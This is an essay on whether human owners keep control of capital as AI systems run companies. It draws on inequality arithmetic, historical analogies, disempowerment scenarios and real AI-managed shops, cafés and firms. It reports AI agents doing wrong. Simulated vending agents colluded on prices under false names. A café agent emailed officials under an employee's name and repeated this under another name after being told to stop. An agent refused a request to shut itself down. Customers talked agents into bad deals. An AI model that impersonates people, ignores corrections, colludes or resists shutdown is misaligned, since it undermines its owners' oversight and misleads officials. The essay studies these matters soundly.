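The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If owners all saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality might settle at around 0.95. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

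Inequality would keep rising beyond that if the rich saved more or earned better returns. They already have access to better investments, because many of the fastest-growing companies are private and ordinary savers can't buy their shares. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to people who started out rich, saved nearly all their income, invested well and stopped their heirs from spending the money. Investing well means roughly following the Kelly rule, under which investors take enough risk to grow their wealth fast but not enough to go bust. If an investment has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it, the rule is to invest 20% of one's wealth each time. An investor who put in everything each time would have a 64% chance of losing it all within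 two rounds.

### Does the biggest saver win?

Suppose two sisters each inherit $10 million of shares in AI-run companies and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends 2% of her wealth each year. After 50 years the first has about $115 million and the second about $42 million, or 36% as much. After 200 years the second has less than 2% as much. These percentages would be the same at any rate of return, as long as both sisters earned the same rate.

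The sister who spends is still four times as rich as she was. She has lost ground only relative to her sister, which matters if they both want the same beach house or if money buys political power. Mowshowitz would gladly accept a very rich future in which other people owned whole galaxies, but he agrees that people often have good reason to fear inequality because it leads to power. Mistakes are also harder to recover from. When most income came from work, the children of a family that wasted its fortune could earn another, but without wages they could not.

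The same reasoning could apply to companies. A company that spends part of its profits on people grows more slowly than one that reinvests everything, so perhaps only the second kind survives. Critch feared something like this in the production web scenario. Christiano replied that looking after human values takes very few resources, even over cosmic timescales, citing an argument by Carl Shulman.

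Shulman imagined two civilisations that start to settle the universe at the same time, one that wants only to expand and another that wants to fill the stars with happy lives. The second can send out the same fast probes and start making lives good only after they arrive. The extra instructions might slow its probes by a trillionth, which would leave them a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe limits how far they can reach, so this gap can't grow forever.

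The sisters' result also changes if the second one spends a fixed $200,000 a year instead of 2% of her wealth. With a 5% return on capital, her wealth levels off at about 60% of her sister's. With a 100% return, which might be possible in an economy of robot factories, it levels off at 98%. Faster growth means that keeping people alive and comfortable takes a smaller share of their wealth, unless their wants grow just as fast.

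Critch accepted that the long-run cost was tiny, but thought that ignoring human values could still be a real advantage early on, when companies were competing for position. This is plausible if an early lead lets one company shut out the rest. The danger then comes from what the leader does to its rivals, which the sisters' example leaves out because neither sister can take the other's shares. Saving rates alone are a weak reason to expect people to lose everything.

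### How could owners lose?

Mowshowitz calls the conclusion of *Capital in the 22nd Century* "basic math" if its unstated assumptions hold. These are that people remain the main owners of capital, that they invest sensibly among minds far more capable than theirs, and that everyone respects their property however much they own. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, addresses narrower questions, such as whether labour's share of income would fall to zero. Mowshowitz thinks most of the economists who replied missed the bigger question of why capital would stay in human hands.

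The blog post *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* gives reasons to doubt that human shareholders would keep control. Before the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players or lost their importance altogether, even though factories and railways needed huge investments, which should have benefited them more than anyone.

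One reason was that the valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories. Most of the growth came from new firms in which the old owners had no stake. Even today, no fund lets investors own a share of every startup. The old owners also didn't know what the new businesses were worth. Suppose a field earns its landlord $10,000 a year, and a factory on the same site would make $1 million. A landlord who knew this could ask for nearly $1 million in rent. But this landlord knows only farming and has to compete with others who have fields to let, so he gladly accepts $20,000. The industrialist keeps the rest and uses it to build a second factory.

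If AI systems could own property, they might take the industrialist's place, and even small losses in people's share of the economy would compound. If people kept 99% of their share in each round of growth, they would have about half of it left after 69 rounds. If they kept only 50%, they would have less than 1% left after seven. The post suggests that established owners keep less than half in practice.

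This calculation assumes that money moves only from people to AI systems. But governments could tax what AI systems earned, and Davidson expects competition to leave AI systems almost nothing to save. A reader of the post also objected that aligned AI would change the comparison, because it would be as if many of the industrialists and their workers had devoted themselves to making the aristocrats richer. This is a good objection, and it means that alignment would protect human shareholders better than their legal ownership could.

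Shareholders could lose control of a company long before they lost money. The post argues that investors already have little power over managers beyond preventing the worst abuses. Someone with shares in 500 companies can't follow any of them as closely as a full-time manager does. In the production web scenario, boards give up even their regular check-ins. An owner could use a second AI to audit the first, but if both were copies of the same model, they might make the same mistakes.

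Governments and armed groups can take ownership directly. Trammell and Patel accept that a ruling elite with robot soldiers could put down a revolution without popular support. Such an elite could also take other people's shares. Drago and Laine aren't sure whether AI makes coups easier, because fewer people would have to agree before an army acted, but its commanders could be more certain that it would obey. A state that depended on AI rents, as some states depend on oil, would also have an obvious reason to take over the companies.

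Drago and Laine doubt that voters will force the rich to share. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which found that large reductions have always come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. But that history also weakens their claim that owners would have a permanent advantage, because owners have lost their wealth in such upheavals before, and a rapid handover to AI could cause another.

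AI systems might also ignore the law. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares relying on legal ownership to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson also finds it odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities still obeying the property law of 2025.

Neither of them shows that AI would want to break the law, and Assadi gives a reason why it might not. But they are right that ownership depends on enforcement. Legal title has value only while courts, police and most other people, or most other machines, are prepared to enforce it.

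### Landlords, aristocrats, pensioners and shareholders

People have often owned things that they didn't manage, so there is some history to compare with.

| Owners | Title | Income | Direction | Why AI may be different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absentee landlords | Kept while the state protected it | Rent, less what their agents took | Mostly left to agents | A landlord knew roughly what a field should earn |
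| Aristocrats after industrialisation | Many kept it, others lost it in revolutions and land reforms | Fell as a share of the economy | Lost to governments and industrialists | Aristocrats couldn't own the industrialists, but people might own AI |
| Pensioners | Usually kept | Usually paid | Almost none, apart from votes in elections | Workers expect to grow old, but AI systems don't expect to become human |
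| Shareholders in large corporations | Kept | Dividends and rising share prices | Mostly left to managers | Courts can punish human managers |

Absentee landlords show that an owner can live far away for generations and still collect rent. In the nineteenth century, many owners of Irish estates lived in England and left the work to agents. A landlord could tell if the rent from a farm was too low, because farms changed slowly and neighbouring farms were similar. The owner of an AI-run company would find it harder to tell what the business ought to earn if it changed every week. The Irish landlords eventually lost their estates when political opinion turned against them and the government lent tenants the money to buy the land.

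One reader of the aristocracy post pointed out that the heirs of European nobility are still rich on average. Others replied that people notice the families that survived. In the eighteenth century about 2% of Europeans were nobles, and few of their descendants can still be living on rents from land. The post says that a moderately rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several hundred years ago. Human owners could likewise end up with more comfort and less power.

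Hanson compares human shareholders to pensioners. Workers seldom take pensioners' savings, partly because they will grow old themselves and partly because many have elderly parents. AI systems would have neither reason. Pensioners also vote, and human shareholders could too, as long as elections still decided what governments did.

The comparison with shareholders is the most encouraging. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described how ownership and control had separated in large American corporations. A big company had so many shareholders that none of them could direct it, and the managers who did owned few of its shares. Shareholders have often done very well since then, so owners can go for decades without directing a company and still receive income from it.

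But shareholders had help that they might not have with AI-run companies. A human manager wants a salary and a good reputation, and can go to prison for fraud. Accountants can understand the company's books. If managers run a company badly, its share price falls, and a rival can buy it and replace them. This last check is the most likely to survive, because owners of an AI-run company could still switch to a different AI manager. It would fail if every available manager was the same model, or if the current one could block its own replacement.

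### Anthropic's shareholders

Some companies deny public investors control from the start. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that each public share carries one vote, but that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the vote. Someone who bought every share on sale still could not outvote the co-founders.

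However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the founders, elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and as leaving the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' voting control ends after their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote.

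The filing therefore divides title, income and direction among different people at one of the companies building AI. Public shareholders get title and a claim on future profits but almost no say in how the company is run. The founders could give away most of their income from the company and still control it. The trustees choose most of the directors without directly owning any stock. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that this could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but also leaves a small group to decide how safe and how widely available the company's AI should be.

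This arrangement shows that a company can offer the public shares that carry almost no say in how it is run. It isn't evidence that AI is taking control, because everyone with power in it is human. An AI-run company might try to sell shares on similar terms, but if its shareholders were unhappy, they would have no founders or trustees to persuade.

### What would keep owners in control?

To keep directing the company, an owner must be able to reject her AI manager's recommendations and have the rejection take effect. She needs software that accepts her decision, honest advice from a system the manager doesn't control, and a state willing and able to enforce her rights.

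People who want to protect human owners disagree about whether AI systems should own property. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* proposes stopping AI populations from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves independently. If AI systems could not own property, no wealth could pass to them, and no company could exist without a human owner.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) recommend the opposite. They use game theory to argue that, under present law, humans and AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would greatly harm both. They would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides would gain more from peaceful trade than from fighting. They imagine that AI would still want to hire people, for example to maintain data centres, whereas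 Assadi's version doesn't depend on this.

Mowshowitz sees problems whether or not AI systems can own property. They would find it very hard to do business without it, but if they had it, they would invest better than people and end up with nearly all the capital, even if nobody took anything from humans.

Whether to let AIs own property depends on how well alignment works. An AI that does what its owner wants doesn't need property to keep it loyal, and giving it some would only reduce people's share. But if an AI has goals of its own, it might accumulate wealth whatever the law said, and a legal stake could make it less likely to attack the system. Governments may have to choose before they know which kind of AI they have.

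Owners also depend on controlling the state. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some power even after companies stopped needing their work, because many people may still be able to cause destruction. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that a state run by machines would have less to fear from weapons that mostly endanger humans, such as biological ones. The threat would also give the state a reason to watch its citizens more closely or reduce their number. The reply is convincing, and it suggests that elections and courts are much better protection, as long as they still work.

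### Most people own very little

Most people own few or no shares, so keeping control of them is not their main problem. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023, the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of all public company shares held by American households, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorest half owned 1%. On average, someone in the top 1% held 2,700 times as much as someone in the bottom half. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

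People in the poorer half have about half their wealth in property, usually their homes. A cheap house would be a poor investment in an automated economy, because it doesn't help anyone make robots or computers. Its price also depends partly on how close it is to other people and their jobs, and that closeness would matter less. Families in poor countries could be even worse off. Their countries have been catching up by putting cheap labour to better use, which would no longer work if robots were cheaper. Drago and Laine doubt that rich countries would extend a basic income to foreigners.

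Trammell and Patel would spread ownership with a steep tax on large fortunes. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and top up small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. They would also make it easier for small investors to pool their money and for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had already raised $141 billion when it filed to go public, so ordinary investors missed its early growth.

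Taxing capital is difficult because investors can move it. If one country raises its tax, an investor with equal amounts there and in another country can leave her existing investments in place and put everything new into the other country. At a 5% return, she would have twice as much in the lower-tax country as in the first after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take no more than a year. A country that raised its tax without the others could therefore lose investment much faster in an automated economy than it would today, and Trammell and Patel think only an international agreement would solve this.

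Even after a successful redistribution, some families would sell their shares and spend the money. Without wages, they could never buy the shares back, so Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend what they own.

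## How far have real companies gone?

By late 2026, AI agents were managing a few real businesses, including office shops, a gift shop, a café and three small internet companies. People still owned these businesses and could overrule the agents, so none had gone past stage 4 of the handover. The sums involved were small, and the gift shop and the café were losing money.

### A fridge with an AI manager

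In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents with real money, put a Claude model in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs employees filled the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also posed as the wholesaler.

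Claudius found suppliers quickly, but it ran the shop badly and lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and it gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced the end of discount codes, then brought them back within days. On April 1 it claimed it would wear a blue blazer and deliver orders in person.

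Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which was one of the most effective changes. Claudius opened shops in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

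Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights the two agents ended up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Hadfield and Koh expect this weakness in an economy of agents that are copies of one another.

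In the second phase, Claudius served honest customers well, but dishonest or playful ones could still talk it into bad decisions. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree on a price for onions months in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had won an election for chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tried out the system got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

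Between the two reports, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) admitted that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. By June 2026, the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson was much more positive about the office vending machine. "I don't actually think humans can do much better," he told Fortune in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). But an office fridge is an easy business to run, because its customers are colleagues a few steps away, and many of them had grown tired of playing tricks on it.

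### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a vending business for a simulated year, and its score is its average final balance over five attempts. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, which is hard to reconcile with Petersson's remark unless the real machine is much easier to run.

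In a version that Andon Labs published in August 2026, three models ran competing machines on the same busy street and could email one another under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging $11,182. That is about 18% of the human estimate, but the estimate is for the ordinary test, without AI rivals on the same street. More capable models have also come out since August.

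The models began to coordinate their prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Critch thought automated companies might find it easy to cooperate on simple goals, and these agents did try. But each could win customers by breaking the agreement, which is the difficulty Christiano raised. One simulation can't settle that argument, though it shows that AI sellers may try to fix prices even when their owners haven't suggested it.

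### An AI that hires and fires

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent named Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the brand, the stock (books, candles, games and prints), the prices and the opening hours, commissioned a mural, and interviewed and hired two full-time workers. The founders signed the three-year lease and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

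SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day. Luna also predicted a profit within three months. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders said this was unlikely, and they were right. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. A visiting reporter had to order a soda from Luna by telephone, even though a clerk was at the counter.

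*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in the name of its AI agent, Luna, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks its human "Board" for help when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. One clerk described a smaller role, telling *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still called Luna a "decent manager", partly because it was flexible about time off.

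In August, Luna dismissed a worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

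Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna gave months of warnings and extra training, though some of that patience was forgetfulness. This was the opposite of the ruthless treatment Davis fears workers would get from companies without human managers. Anthropic also suspects that training its models to be helpful makes them too kind to be good at business, so a company that trained a model to maximise profit might get a much harsher manager.

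The company's café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April, has an agent named Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona was given a lease and brief instructions, and it arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits, and hired baristas through job sites. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks. Mona also sold 300 coffees for $952 to a customer who wanted to give them away, and let a startup name a pastry after itself for $317. If the revenue figure includes those two deals, they made up more than a quarter of it.

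The early boom faded. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) reported that by May 11 total sales were only a little over $5,700, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, mostly because of one-time setup costs. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, before counting coffee, rent or baristas.

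Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Andon Labs blames much of the bad ordering on memory. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and Mona loses access to old orders when they drop out of that text. A better record of past orders might fix this.

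In a more worrying failure, Mona sent emails to the city's alcohol licensing department in an employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name. The harm was slight, but an owner who wants to control a company needs an agent that applies instructions to later, similar cases.

One of the baristas wasn't worried about his own job, but told Brooks that "the middle bosses" should be worried about theirs. In both of these businesses, AI took over management before physical work, as in the main version of the production web. No human manager lost a job, since Andon Labs had never employed one at either business.

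### Three companies under new management

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, tried buying businesses that already had customers. In July 2026 it planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail company and double that company's revenue within six months. Its AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while people would sign the purchase documents, set up the banking and file the taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

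By November, Skyfall had bought three small digital businesses and assigned Steve-001, a network of agents, to run them. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, so these companies are at about stage 4. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that one company had raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's revenue was 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge.

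An increase of 127.7% would take a company's revenue from $10,000 a month to $22,770. This is the best result of any of these trials, but it measures revenue, not profit. If the agents spent an extra $15,000 a month on advertising to gain $12,770 in sales, the business would be worse off. Skyfall supplied the figures itself, just before launching its product. It also owns three companies, which gives it three chances at a success to publicize, and one large customer can double a small company's sales. Results for all three after a year, with profits and the cost of the AI, would be much better evidence.

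Stanciuc also describes a website update in which a growth agent gave the job to an engineering agent and the two kept passing it back and forth. One lacked the access it needed, and neither took responsibility. Steve eventually changed its rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disputes. A human manager would have noticed the loop quickly, but Steve did change how the company was organised, which is part of a manager's job.

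Skyfall was looking for companies run by their owners alone or with a few staff and contractors, and any workers would get a "generous departure package". Workers in Critch's story also leave on generous terms. A small online company is the easiest to automate because it has no shelves to stock and few workers to compensate.

### One employee, many agents

Polsia sells agents that run small companies, and its only employee is its founder, Ben Broca. Customers pay $49 a month plus 20% of whatever their AI-run company earns. Noqta's *Autonomous AI Companies* (2026), a guide that urges entrepreneurs to try such services, puts Polsia's revenue at close to $10 million a year. In May 2026, Polsia announced that it had raised $30 million at a valuation of $250 million. Agents drafted some of the material for investors and scheduled the outreach to them.

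That valuation is a quarter of the billion dollars that Altman and Amodei had in mind. It is also about 25 times a year's revenue, so it depends mostly on growth that hasn't happened yet. Polsia loses money on its early customers because AI models cost so much to run. If customers pay $49 and use $70 worth of AI, each new one adds to the loss, so the company needs the price of AI to fall.

Anyone checking a claim that a one-person company reached a billion dollars should also ask how much of its sales went straight to suppliers. If agents write the advertisements and answer the complaints, the only employee is responsible for thousands of promises he never read.

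NanoCorp, a similar service, had launched 11,000 "autonomous companies" by May 2026 and was earning about $800,000 a year from them. That is about $73 a year per company, less than Polsia charges for two months. NanoCorp lets people start for free, and its software can name a product, build a web page and set up payments in minutes, so many of the 11,000 may be little more than a web page. According to Noqta's guide, AI is reliable for writing posts, finding potential customers and answering simple support questions, but not yet for signing contracts or authorising large payments.

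### Where the trials stand on the handover stages

| Business | What people still do | Money | Nearest handover stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, second phase | Restock, approve purchases and undo bad deals | Few loss-making weeks | 3 |
| Andon Market | Serve customers, employ the staff and review dismissals | $100,000 down to $60,000 in about five months | 3 |
| Andon Café | Make and serve the coffee, and employ the staff | Sales often no higher than the cost of the AI | 3 |
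| Skyfall's three companies | Set direction and approve the main decisions | Revenue up 127.7% at one, down 3% at another | 4 |
| Polsia | The founder directs the agents | Nearly $10 million a year in revenue, with losses on early customers | Between 3 and 4 |

The gift shop doesn't fit neatly into one stage, because Luna set the strategy by deciding what kind of shop it would be, while people still carry the boxes. The founder of the parts supplier probably wouldn't let software choose what the company makes while she still had to approve the software's steel orders. Andon Labs could hand over strategy early because it had no existing business to protect.

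Most companies are at a much earlier stage. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That figure includes both a bakery that drafts its emails with a chatbot and a company with agents in every department. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had stopped growing. AI may save staff some time at the other 63%, but replacing whole layers of management would probably have affected profits. This fits the slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, with AI laboratories well ahead of their customers.

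### Bank accounts, liability and the off switch

Claudius could not pay for goods without asking a person. Luna has a card, but Andon Labs can cancel it. Such limits are loosening. In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering outsiders Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses, which gives agents access to banking, email and telephones. Anyone who uses Pion to hand a company over to agents has to decide how much they may spend without notifying a person.

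Legal responsibility has stayed with people and their companies. Andon Labs formally employs the workers at both the shop and the café, with guaranteed pay, so nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The café also passed a Swedish labour inspection, though Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. At this café, an injured customer could seek compensation from the company that holds the lease. If the café were one of Bayern's memberless companies, it might have no owner and little money left to claim.

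The owners can also still switch the agents off. In a test with about 25 journalists at Fortune, one asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. Vendo refused, but the journalist was like a customer, and a shop assistant shouldn't close the shop because a customer asks. Vendo had also rejected a forged letter of authorisation. The refusal would matter far more if Andon Labs had given the order, or if Vendo could stop the company from cutting off its computing power.

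The production web depends on AI-run firms taking customers from companies that keep human managers. Neither the shop nor the café has come close to that. An ordinary owner might have closed them by now, but Andon Labs keeps them open to study their mistakes. Some of their customers also come because an AI is in charge, an attraction that would disappear if AI-run businesses were common. But Luna launched on a model that others have since surpassed, so its losses are weak evidence about what a shop that opened in 2027 could do.

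These businesses also don't form an economy of their own. Luna and Mona buy from ordinary suppliers and sell to people. The simulated vending machines came closer, since AI agents bargained with one another, but those agents competed for the same customers. In a production web, the businesses would have to supply each other with everything they needed, including electricity, repairs and new machines.

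Owners in the scenarios usually lose control after years of good results have led them to stop checking. Andon Labs has spent months looking for mistakes by its agents and has found many, so it has had little temptation to approve anything unread. A better test would need a profitable AI-run company whose owner is busy with other work. Every few months, researchers could add a harmful proposal to the routine ones and record whether the owner still refused it.
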